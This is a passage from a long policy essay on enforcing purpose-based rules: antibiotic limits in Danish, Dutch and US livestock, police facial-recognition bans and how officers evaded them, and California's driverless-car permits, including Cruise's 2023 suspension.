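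Total antibiotic use in Danish animals fell 35% between 1996 and 2003, while use for treatment roughly doubled, according to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*. If total use in 1996 was 100 units, it was 65 in 2003, all of it for treatment. Treatment therefore accounted for about 32 units in 1996 and growth promotion for about 68. By this rough estimate, the increase of about 33 units in treatment offset about half of the drop in growth promotion.

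That estimate is probably too high, because Denmark was also raising more pigs. For each kilogram of pig produced, Danish pig farms used 100 milligrams of antibiotic in 1992, 31 in 1999 and 49 in 2008. On this measure, about a quarter of the fall had been reversed by 2008. The ban also doesn't account for the whole fall, since the government had capped vets' profits from selling antibiotics in the mid-1990s.

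When farms stopped giving growth promoters to piglets, much of the extra antibiotic treatment that followed was probably for sick pigs, not growth promotion relabelled as treatment. Vigre and colleagues compared 68 farms before and after the change. In the first year, the odds that a farm treated pigs for diarrhoea on a given day rose 2.5-fold, but treatment for other diseases did not increase. Some farms had serious trouble and others almost none. If farmers had only been relabelling, treatment for other diseases should have risen too. The increase also suggests that the growth promoters had been preventing diarrhoea, and that the line between growth promotion and treatment was never sharp. The sample was weak, because vets picked the farms and fewer than half of the 150 chosen supplied usable records.

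#### Resistance

After the avoparcin ban, vancomycin resistance in the main species of enterococcus fell in Danish chickens, to below 3% by 2005, but it hardly changed in pigs for several years. Hammerum and colleagues explain that in pigs the gene for vancomycin resistance sat on the same piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to tylosin, which farmers were still using. Tylosin therefore also favoured bacteria that resisted vancomycin. Vancomycin resistance in pigs fell in 1999 and 2000, after farmers had sharply cut their use of tylosin. A ban on one drug can therefore fail if a drug that is still legal selects for the same bacteria.

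There is less evidence on healthy people. From 2002 Danish researchers tested 485 volunteers and found the main resistant species in only three, but they had no comparable survey from before the ban. A Dutch study did have an earlier survey, and *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock* reports that resistant enterococci declined in both animals and healthy people within two years of the Dutch avoparcin ban. But in Sweden, which gave up growth promoters in 1986, the share of healthy chickens with resistant enterococci rose from under 1% in 2000 to over 40% in 2005, according to *Antibiotic Resistance among Gastrointestinal Bacteria in Broilers*.

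Nobody has shown how many hospital infections the bans prevented. The United States never licensed avoparcin, yet by 2000 about 26% of enterococci from American patients' blood resisted vancomycin, because hospitals used so much vancomycin. Most strains from hospital epidemics also differ genetically from those in farm animals. The bans were still beneficial because they reduced a reservoir of resistance genes that might have reached patients, but doctors' prescribing probably mattered more at the time.

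#### Production

Opponents of the ban predicted sicker animals and more expensive meat. *Antimicrobial Growth Promoters and Salmonella spp., Campylobacter spp. in Poultry and Swine* (Evans and Wegener, 2003) found instead that *Salmonella* became less common in chickens, pigs and pork, and that *Campylobacter* in chickens did not change. Young pigs grew faster in 2008 than in 1992 and died at about the same rate.

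Critics reply that piglet deaths rose from 2.7% in the year before the withdrawal to 3.5% in the year after. Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017) answer in *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* that the rise was part of a longer trend, probably unrelated to the ban, and that deaths were falling again by 2002. Aarestrup helped to document the Danish reform and so has a stake in its reputation, but a trend over many years is better evidence than a comparison of two. The trend still doesn't rule out a small harm from the ban, since Danish farms were improving their housing and breeding and might have done slightly better with growth promoters. In a working paper, *The Banning of Anti-Microbial Growth Promoters and Farm Efficiency Effects*, Lawson, Sauer and colleagues (2007) found no effect on overall productivity, because farmers adjusted what they bought and produced.

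### The Dutch case: a ban without a total

The European Union banned avoparcin as a growth promoter in 1997 and did the same for four more antibiotics, including tylosin, in 1999. In 2002 its governments agreed to ban all antibiotic growth promoters from 1 January 2006. The ban applied in every member state, but farmers could still use antibiotics to treat and prevent disease.

In the Netherlands, farmers' use of antibiotics as medicine roughly doubled between 1999 and 2007, while growth promoters were disappearing, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion* from the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. Vets had to prescribe these drugs, so each dose had a lawful purpose on paper, but no rule limited a farm's total use. Outbreaks of multi-resistant bacteria, some of them linked to livestock, then put pressure on the government.

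It set targets for total use. Compared with 2009, Dutch farms were to use 20% less by 2011, 50% less by 2013 and 70% less by 2015. To reach them, the government and the industry built a system in which:

- farms must register all the antibiotics they use in central databases;
- since 2012 only vets may dispense antibiotics, and each farm must have a contract with one vet;
- farmers may keep a small stock of the less critical drugs, under strict conditions, and must record each treatment;
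- the Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Institute, an independent body, compares each farm with others of its type and sets a threshold above which the farm must act.

The institute also rates vets, which no country had done before, according to *Monitoring of Farm-Level Antimicrobial Use to Guide Stewardship*. A vet whose farms are likely to exceed their thresholds gets a poor score. A farmer with one contracted vet can't hide a high total by spreading prescriptions among several vets.

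Antibiotic use in Dutch livestock fell 56%, from 495 tonnes in 2009 to 217 tonnes in 2013, according to *A summary index for antimicrobial resistance in food animals in the Netherlands*. It fell in every major farm species. Progress slowed in 2014, when use was 58% below the 2009 level, far short of the 70% cut targeted for 2015. By 2022 the reduction had reached 77.4%, and resistance had also fallen in the gut bacteria that Dutch laboratories monitor, according to *The development and application of performance indicators to assess veterinarians' adherence*.

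Some of the Dutch fall would probably have happened without the targets. The Netherlands had been a heavy user, so its farms had easy cuts to make. Sales also fell across Europe, by 50% over 12 years of monitoring according to FVE's *What gets measures gets managed* (2025), a statement from Europe's federation of vets. But the Dutch fall was steeper, and its timing is hard to explain without the targets. Use rose while the government regulated only the purpose, then fell by more than half within four years once the government was also counting the total.

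The European trend has since weakened. Sales for food animals rose by 5.1% in 2024 while the estimated weight of the animals hardly changed, according to UEVP's *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials*. One year's rise may reflect stockpiling or an outbreak. Since 2022, EU law has barred farmers from using antibiotics to make up for poor hygiene or husbandry, but Nunan (2026), in *Is Europe losing its focus on reducing farm antibiotic use?*, sees little evidence that governments apply this rule properly. To enforce it, an inspector would have to show that a farm's pigs were ill because of how the farmer kept them.

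### The American label change

The American government took much longer to act. The FDA proposed restricting penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed in 1977, but withdrew the proposals in 2011. In 2013 it asked drug companies to voluntarily remove growth promotion from the approved uses of "medically important" antibiotics, those that matter in human medicine. The companies agreed. From January 2017, no such drug had a label that allowed growth promotion, and farmers needed a vet's approval to put one in feed or water.

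Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by a third from 2016 to 2017, according to Farm Forward's *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026). Farm Forward campaigns against intensive farming, but its figures come from the FDA. Several large food companies were already reducing antibiotics in response to customers, so the label change wasn't the only cause. After 2017, sales were fairly stable for six years.

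US sales of medically important antibiotics for livestock rose 16% in 2024, to about 7.1 million kg, according to the FDA's latest annual figures. That was still 27% below the 2015 peak, but sales had been 36% below it in 2022. Between 2016 and 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, but rose 14% for turkeys.

The turkey industry blames the American increase on a respiratory virus, which antibiotics can't cure, and the bacterial infections that follow it. Farm Forward blames crowded housing and fast-growing breeds, and notes that British producers have had the same virus since the 1980s and still cut antibiotic use in turkeys by 82% from 2014 to 2024. The British record is a good reason to doubt that the virus made the American increase unavoidable. The federal data can't show which explanation is right, because drug companies report their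 sales, not how farmers use the drugs.

The main criticism of the American rule is that it still allows antibiotics for preventing disease. The labels let vets approve them for healthy animals that might fall ill, and in 2026 the FDA said that more than 100 antibiotics for feed had no defined limit on how long farmers could give them. A low dose given over a long period to prevent disease is hard to distinguish from a growth promoter, and it selects for resistance in the same way. American regulators had never clearly separated the two purposes. Evans and Wegener noted in 2003 that growth promotion in the United States included an element of prevention that Europe didn't allow.

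Giving antibiotics to prevent disease is sometimes good medicine, for instance when a few birds in a shed are sick and the rest soon will be. Critics object to routine preventive use. *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 60 groups asked the FDA to withdraw its approvals of livestock antibiotics for disease prevention. Farm Forward, one of the petitioners, says the groups also wanted reduction targets for each type of livestock, and that the FDA had not replied by 21 October.

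### How to enforce a rule about purpose

The bans on growth promotion were easy to enforce because growth promoters were separate products. European feed mills bought them as additives, with no prescription, so a government could withdraw the authorisation and check the mills without asking farmers about their motives. The American label change worked similarly.

The harder task was policing the same drugs when vets prescribed them. Requiring a prescription helps because it ties each purchase to a diagnosis and a named vet, and it gives regulators fewer people to monitor. About 70 specialised vets prescribe all the antibiotics for Denmark's 30 million pigs a year, according to PIG-PARADIGM's *Impact for veterinarians, decision makers and authorities on veterinary regulation* (2026). But vets depend on farmers for their income, and Dutch vets signed the prescriptions throughout the years when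 antibiotic use doubled. Denmark reduced this conflict of interest by limiting what vets could earn from the drugs.

Records let officials compare prescriptions. Since 2000, Denmark's VetStat database has recorded the farm, species, age group, disease, drug, amount, date and prescribing vet for each purchase of antibiotics for farm animals. In 2010 the government used it to launch the Yellow Card scheme for pig farms, with limits initially set at twice the average use for each age group. A farm over its limit had to get an action plan from its vet. If it stayed over, it faced unannounced inspections at its own expense and could lose the right to repeat prescriptions and to keep antibiotics for feed or water. The government aimed to cut use by 10% by 2013. Use per pig fell by 25% between 2009 and 2011.

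Under a limit like this, an official doesn't have to prove why a farmer gave a drug. The limit uses quantity as a proxy for both purpose and resistance, so it can be unfair to a careful farmer whose herd happens to be sick. A limit in kilograms would reward farmers for switching to potent drugs that work at small doses, and some of these are the ones doctors most need. Denmark therefore counts daily doses and gives some drugs more weight than others. In 2026, the authorities cut the limit for weaned piglets from 17.2 to 13.8 weighted doses per 100 animals a day (Bønløkke, 2026, *Skærpede Gult kort-grænser*). For drugs with no extra weight, the new limit allows about one piglet in seven to be under treatment on an average day.

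The Danish system still has gaps. In 2026 inspectors found breaches on 22 of 50 pig farms picked for high antibiotic use, and penalised more than half of the pig vets they checked (Ipsen, 2026, *Fødevarestyrelsen fandt regelbrud i 44 procent af kontrollerede grisebesætninger*). On nearly half of the farms, almost every piglet had received antibiotics very early in life during 2024. That looks like routine prevention prescribed under a diagnosis, though farms picked for high use are not typical.

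The EU's 2022 ban on medicinal zinc, which farmers gave to piglets against diarrhoea, also made matters worse by increasing antibiotic use in piglets, according to DTU's *EU ban on medicinal zinc for animals* (2023). Total antibiotic use in Danish pigs grew for three years running and reached 74.88 tonnes in 2025. The animal-welfare group Dyrenes Beskyttelse complained in *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026) that the government had missed a target, set in 2018, of cutting use by 8% by the end of 2023, and had moved the date to 2027.

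*Tegn på markant fald i antibiotikaforbruget hos grise* (Bønløkke, 2026) reports that antibiotic use fell markedly in the first half of 2026, after the government had lowered the Yellow Card limits but before it had named any farm for exceeding them. In November, B.T.'s *Højt forbrug af antibiotika i svinestalde bliver taget op af grisefirepart* (2026) reported that the farming industry expected to reach the 2027 target a year early.

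## Limits on police use of facial recognition

By May 2024, 21 American cities and counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police from using facial recognition, software that compares a face in one image with a collection of other faces (MacMillan, *Washington Post*, 2024). The European Union has banned most live use of it since February 2025. These limits bind the police, who run the searches, keep the records and would normally investigate a breach, whereas a Danish official can check a farmer's antibiotic purchases in a database that the farmer doesn't control. Officers in several cities evaded their bans, and New Orleans and Virginia dropped theirs within two years.

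### From a photograph to a suspect

A police search usually starts with a *probe image*, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every face in a *gallery*, which may hold mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures copied from social media. It then ranks the closest faces. An examiner looks through the top candidates, sometimes dozens, and picks one or none.

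The ranking measures only resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, the software can still return the faces that look most like the culprit's, all of them belonging to innocent people. Larger galleries produce more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A search of 1,000 mugshots would rarely produce a false match, but a search of a million photos would produce about ten.

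In live identification, cameras scan everyone who walks past. Software compares each face with a *watch list* of wanted people and alerts officers within seconds if it finds a match. If 20,000 people pass a camera in a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, officers receive 20 false alerts, even if no wanted person walks past.

### Wrongful arrests, unequal errors and surveillance

The first known wrongful arrest based on facial recognition in the United States followed a 2018 theft from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police ran an image from the security video through facial recognition software, which returned a photo of Robert Williams. Detectives put his photo in a set of six and showed them to a Shinola employee, who had watched the video but had not been there during the theft. The employee picked Williams, and the police arrested him. The city later paid him $300,000, according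 to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group that represented Williams, knew of at least 14 such arrests nationwide by 2026, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. In some cases, officers seem to have trusted the software even though the person they arrested plainly did not match the suspect. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when they arrested her for carjacking in 2023.

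Six of the seven people whose cases MacMillan counted in 2024 were Black. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, found in 2019 that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. The choice of whom to search for adds to the imbalance. In 2023, 97 of the 102 people whose faces Detroit police searched for were Black, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025).

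More accurate software would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would worsen the third harm by making it easier for the police to follow anyone through a city. People who want to prevent mistakes can therefore accept a rule on how officers check a match, but people who fear surveillance will want to limit the cameras or ban the tool.

### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco adopted the first city ban in May 2019. The city's Administrative Code bars city departments from obtaining, keeping, accessing or using face recognition technology on city-issued software or devices, and from using information obtained from it. The code defines the technology as any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face. The ban does not cover shops, residents or federal agencies, and it exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

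The city's police were not using facial recognition when the ban passed, as MIT Technology Review noted at the time. The ban therefore did not end any existing use, and the city has no earlier level of use to compare with later years.

Within months the city had to address ordinary devices that include the technology, such as phones that unlock when they recognise their owner. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) let departments keep such products if the feature came from the manufacturer, nobody could delete it, the department had not bought the product for it, and staff did not use it. San Francisco therefore relied on its employees not to use the capability, whereas the FCC had made manufacturers lock reprogrammable routers.

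The ordinance's penalties are light. Anyone affected by a breach must first notify the city, which has 30 days to correct it. If the city does not, that person can ask a court to order compliance and can recover legal costs, but there is no fine. A search takes seconds, so by the time anyone complains, the city can correct little except its policy. Few people will complain, because prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants that facial recognition was used to identify them.

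The law also exempts a department that receives a facial recognition result it did not request, as long as the department records it in an annual report. This protects an officer who opens an unexpected email, but it gives departments a reason to get results without asking for them.

Voters loosened the related surveillance rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. Police may now use a new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for it, and may keep using it after that unless the Board of Supervisors rejects the policy. The measure also allowed exemptions from the surveillance chapter for police cameras and drones. The ban on facial recognition stayed in the code, but a local commentary, 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*, argues that Proposition E and the spread of private cameras have made it ineffective.

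### Asking the neighbours

Police departments routinely share information, so officers barred from running facial recognition searches often know officers elsewhere who are allowed to run them. San Francisco police admitted to asking outside agencies for at least five searches after the ban, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases from 2020 and 2021. They sent some requests to a regional intelligence centre and one to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the requests produced a match. A department spokesman told MacMillan that the requests broke the ordinance, but the city imposed no consequences on the department.

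Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, described a subtler method. Officers, he said, sent flyers of wanted suspects to other departments, which could run the photos unasked and send back a name. San Francisco police called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". In 2020, however, the regional centre sent them a facial recognition lead on a man they later charged over a shooting. The police said they had not asked for the search and had identified him by other means. The exemption for unrequested results makes it hard to tell a lawful tip from an arranged one.

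Austin tried to close this gap when it banned facial recognition in June 2020. Its resolution also covered information obtained from the technology, though the city manager could approve exceptions for imminent danger. MacMillan found that Austin officers received at least 13 sets of results from Leander, a suburb 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI, a service with billions of photos taken from the internet. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of them. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other. Some searches appear to have produced matches, including one to a man who was awaiting trial for an armed robbery in 2024 and said he was innocent. Austin's police department said that neither it nor the city had authorised the searches.

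Thirteen searches in Austin and five in San Francisco are small numbers for cities with thousands of serious crimes a year, so the bans probably prevented most of the searches that officers would otherwise have made. But these counts include only searches that appear in emails and official reports, and investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their case files, so the true totals may be much higher.

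Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councillor, had predicted the problem in 2020, when he told colleagues that their ban would be "window dressing" because the city's police could use Pennsylvania's system, which the council did not control. A state ban would leave officers with fewer neighbouring forces to ask for searches.

### New Orleans: a ban, a reversal and a private network

For years New Orleans denied using facial recognition. In November 2020 the local newspaper The Lens reported that officers had been using it without the knowledge of the police chief, Shaun Ferguson. The council banned it a month later, although Ferguson had asked for a delay. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), he argued that the software was no different from members of the public, who also pick out the wrong person when the police publish a photo.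 But members of the public usually pick from the few people they know, whereas the software picks the best likeness out of thousands or millions.

The ban lasted 19 months. Homicides over the two years to May 2022 were 67% higher than over the previous two, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022), and the police force had shrunk to its smallest size in decades. The mayor, the police and a coalition of more than a hundred businesses and community groups wanted the ban lifted, as did the district attorney, who had helped to write it as a councillor. In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police use the software for 39 violent crimes. Police would need a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The ACLU of Louisiana's *ACLU Louisiana issues statement after New Orleans City Council reverses surveillance* reported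 that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted they had no evidence that using the software would reduce violence.

Virginia reversed itself even faster, approving a ban on local police use in 2021 and ending it in July 2022. Reuters attributed the general retreat from such bans to rising crime and lobbying by companies that sell the software. California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Legislators in Virginia and New Orleans changed the law because crime had risen, though nobody had shown that the software had become fairer or that it solved murders.

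The new ordinance required New Orleans police to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. In its first nine months officers made 15 requests, 14 for Black men and one for a Black woman. The police rejected one, an identity-fraud case that fell outside the rules, and cancelled another. The 13 completed searches produced five possible matches, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). Two of the matches were wrong, police arrested a different man in a third case, and the last two cases were still open.

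Meanwhile, officers had begun using a faster system from Project NOLA, a non-profit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. The group has access to about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other buildings. From early 2023, around 200 of them could recognise faces, and they compared passers-by with a list that the group said held more than 30,000 "suspected and known criminals". The software sent the name and location of anyone it matched to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the network had played a role in dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with non-violent crimes. The police left all of these cases out of the reports that the ordinance required. The official route had contributed to one arrest, while Project NOLA claimed at least 34, though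 nobody can check that figure.

Some officials argued that the police had broken no rule because they neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with the group. The district attorney compared its alerts to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. The comparison may be fair when Project NOLA volunteers a tip, but in many cases officers had asked for help. In one, a detective investigating a stolen phone sent Lagarde still images, and Project NOLA identified the man, put him on its watch list and alerted the police when he next walked through the French Quarter. The police report did not mention facial recognition. Because Project NOLA is private, the disclosure rules for public agencies did not apply to it, so defence lawyers had no straightforward way to examine how it made a match.

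The police chief, by then Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the automatic alerts in April 2025 and asked the council to loosen the law. A councillor withdrew the proposed ordinance that August, and Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that matches were still going to the state police and federal agencies. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails, obtained by a privacy researcher, that show officers sending photos to Lagarde as late as November 2025. When the researcher complained, the department replied that such requests did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but the emails are the department's own.

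Limits on live identification have otherwise lasted better than bans on searching. In May 2025, Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia barred police from using live facial recognition, as did at least 19 cities in nine other states. Law may not be the main reason that live use is rare in the United States. Police in Tampa, Florida, tried it in a busy district in 2001, and their logs showed many errors and no correct identifications. Stanley adds that Chicago and Detroit bought similar systems but never turned them on, once officials saw how much opposition they would face.

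### Detroit restricts what a match can do

Detroit kept facial recognition, having bought the software for $1 million in 2017. In 2019 it adopted its first policy, which limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, prohibited live use and defined a match as only a lead. Police arrested Woodruff under that policy in 2023.

A photo line-up is a weak check on a facial recognition match. The software selects the person in a gallery who looks most like the culprit, so a witness shown that person's photo among those of five strangers is likely to choose it too. The witness's identification is not independent evidence, because it rests on the same resemblance as the software's match. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup".

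The settlement of Williams's lawsuit, set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), addresses that problem. Detectives may not hold a photo line-up until they have independent, reliable evidence against the suspect, and a match plus a line-up is never enough for an arrest. Two commanders must approve each arrest or warrant request that follows a match. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show witnesses the photos one at a time, and nobody may tell the witnesses that facial recognition was used.

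Other rules govern the search itself. Police may use only still images, and two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a lead. They must record the quality of the probe image and how many other photos of the same person the gallery holds. If the gallery holds eight photos of a man and the software returned only one, the match is doubtful. Prosecutors receive these records, so defence lawyers may see them. The city police commissioners get weekly figures, and an officer who breaks the policy faces dismissal. Until June 2028, the federal court can enforce the agreement and the police may not propose weakening it.

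Searches have since fallen steeply:

| Year | Searches | Possible matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |

The department credits the stricter policies for the decline. Some of it probably came before the settlement, because the police chief had announced new rules in August 2023, after Woodruff's case. It is hard to rule out that some searches moved to the Michigan State Police, which can run them at Detroit's request. The department says its reports include these searches, but BridgeDetroit was still waiting for state records that would let it check this.

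The three misidentifications that led to lawsuits all happened before the settlement, but that is weak evidence that the new line-up rules work. If Detroit made about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, the three wrongful arrests work out to roughly one per 200 searches. At nine searches a year, the city could expect one about every 20 years even if the safeguards had no effect. So far, the fall in searches has probably protected more people than the checks on each match.

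It is also unclear how much the limits have hurt investigations. Possible matches fell from 40 to one in two years, and some of the lost leads might have solved serious crimes, but the department does not record how many matches lead to an arrest or conviction. Detroit spent almost $2.4 million on the technology up to 2022 and says it now spends nothing.

### Live identification under the EU AI Act

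Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act bans the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, except for certain purposes and with permission for each use. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that this ban applies only to use. A company may develop such a system and sell it to a police force without breaching the ban.

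The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions. Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

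An exception does not by itself authorise anything. Four conditions apply:

1. The member state must pass a law that allows live identification. It may allow only some of the exceptions, or none. Until it does so, the campaign group EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues, the practice is in effect banned there.
2. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they may register it afterwards.
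3. A court, or an independent authority whose decision is binding, must approve each use in advance, under the text of Article 5 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page reproduces. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*.
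4. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person legally on the basis of the system's output alone.

The fourth condition resembles Detroit's original policy, which treated a match as only a lead. It does not prevent the error in Williams's case, because an officer who also uses a line-up is not relying on the output alone.

In summer 2025, police in Frankfurt, in the German state of Hesse, began using live facial recognition in the district around the main railway station. Hesse's interior minister presented the system that August as a way to find missing people, among other aims, according to Euro Security's *AI-supported video analysis* (2025). Doña Carmen, an advice centre for sex workers in the district, had already complained to the state's data protection commissioner. It sued in December 2025 with the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights group.

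In their statement of claim, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the cameras scan everyone who passes and scare clients away from the centre. They also argue that Hesse's police law lacks the detailed rules on human oversight and reporting that Article 5 requires, and that its emergency power falls short of EU standards. This is one side's case, but the Act is probably weak here because its protection depends on each country's own law, and the governments that write these laws also run the police who want the cameras.

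Federal politicians in Germany are considering wider police use of facial recognition. A parliamentary committee has recommended adding a section on real-time biometric detection to a police bill, according to the Bundestag.

### What the evidence says about crime and errors

Few studies have tested whether facial recognition reduces crime. In 2024, the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues compared 268 American cities and found that violent crime and homicide fell more where police had adopted it, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. Two years earlier, a paper led by Johnson had linked adoption to wider racial gaps in arrests overall. Cities choose when to adopt the software, often while also buying cameras or changing how they police, so comparisons like these can't isolate its effect.

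The evidence from New Orleans does not settle the question either. Violent crime there has fallen since the council lifted the ban in 2022, but Reason magazine points out that it also fell in most big American cities without live identification. The one arrest made through the official route could hardly have changed the city's crime rate.

Error counts are just as incomplete. In London, police scan crowds from vans and stop people whom the software matches to a watch list. The city says the programme has never led to a false arrest since it began in 2016, but that count leaves out people whom officers stopped and then released. Big Brother Watch, a civil-liberties group, objects that those people have to prove their innocence. In the United States, the 14 known wrongful arrests are a minimum, because most defendants never learn that the police used the software. Nobody publishes a national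 total of searches to compare them with.

Detroit's settlement required the police to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead, and to tell prosecutors when no independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. The audit could give an error rate for one city. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit but could not immediately supply the findings.

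## Driverless cars: permission by road, speed and weather

A company that wants to sell rides in driverless cars in California must first get permission from two state agencies, and the permission covers only certain roads, speeds, hours and weather. The company's mistakes happen on public roads, whereas a police officer can run a facial recognition search in seconds without anyone outside the department noticing. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Cruise's permission in October 2023 and removed freeways from Waymo's in November 2026.

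### Permits for testing, deployment and fares

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits. The first lets a company test its cars with a trained person in the driver's seat, the second lets it test with the seat empty, and the third, for *deployment*, lets it run a service for the public. The DMV's testing rules, in its *Order to Adopt*, forbid fares. To charge passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires the DMV's permit first, according to San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA.

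The second approval can take months. The DMV widened Waymo's area on 21 November 2025. Waymo applied to the commission in January, and CPUC (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV did.

Each permit is tied to an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the company designed the car to drive itself. A domain might include San Francisco's streets at any hour and exclude freeways and dense fog. The company proposes the domain, and it must list the weather its cars can't handle and explain how they detect it. The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require the company to have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles across the whole domain. It must also submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

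The company needs new approval, and normally another 25,000 test miles, to add a type of road, an area or a car model, change its hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV first allowed heavy trucks in April 2026. They need 500,000 test miles with a driver and 500,000 without, and must mostly stay off streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. A rule about using the cars on certain roads and in certain weather therefore becomes a limit in their software, much as the FCC requires router manufacturers to build in radar detection. Router owners may want to defeat such a limit, but robotaxi passengers have no way to, and the company would risk its permit if it did.

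### From an incident report to a narrower permit

The DMV leaves monitoring to the company, which must watch each car continuously over a communications link with a backup. The company must keep for three years the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision. It must send the DMV the crash reports it files with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Every quarter it must report its mileage and each time a car got stuck in a traffic lane.

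According to SFMTA's earlier account of the system, testing permits required companies to report crashes but deployment permits did not. The DMV extended crash reporting to deployment permits in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment that had begun a year earlier.

Since July 2026 police officers have also been able to write a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) that small fines matter little to a big company. The notices matter more as information, because police officers write them rather than the company's own staff.

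The DMV's main sanction is to narrow or withdraw a company's permission. It can cut the number of cars, remove a type of road, shorten the hours or require a person on board. It normally gives 30 days' notice. If it finds an *imminent hazard*, meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely before anyone could finish an investigation, the order takes effect at once. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the order stays in force in the meantime. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has fixed the problem.

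### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis across San Francisco in 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street downtown and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet.

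Cruise staff met the DMV the next day, and many of them already knew about the dragging. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the second movement. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. The staff had decided to rely on the video and did not describe the dragging aloud.

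The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, effective immediately. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, $112,500 to the CPUC and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. These penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was little compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company. Losing permission to drive did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

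The suspension was quick, but the DMV needed 11 days to find out what had happened because the best evidence belonged to the company under investigation. The New Orleans police had similarly left their live facial recognition arrests out of their reports. But the San Francisco crash had injured a woman in front of witnesses, and a second regulator had its own right to the records.

### Waymo and the freeways, November 2026

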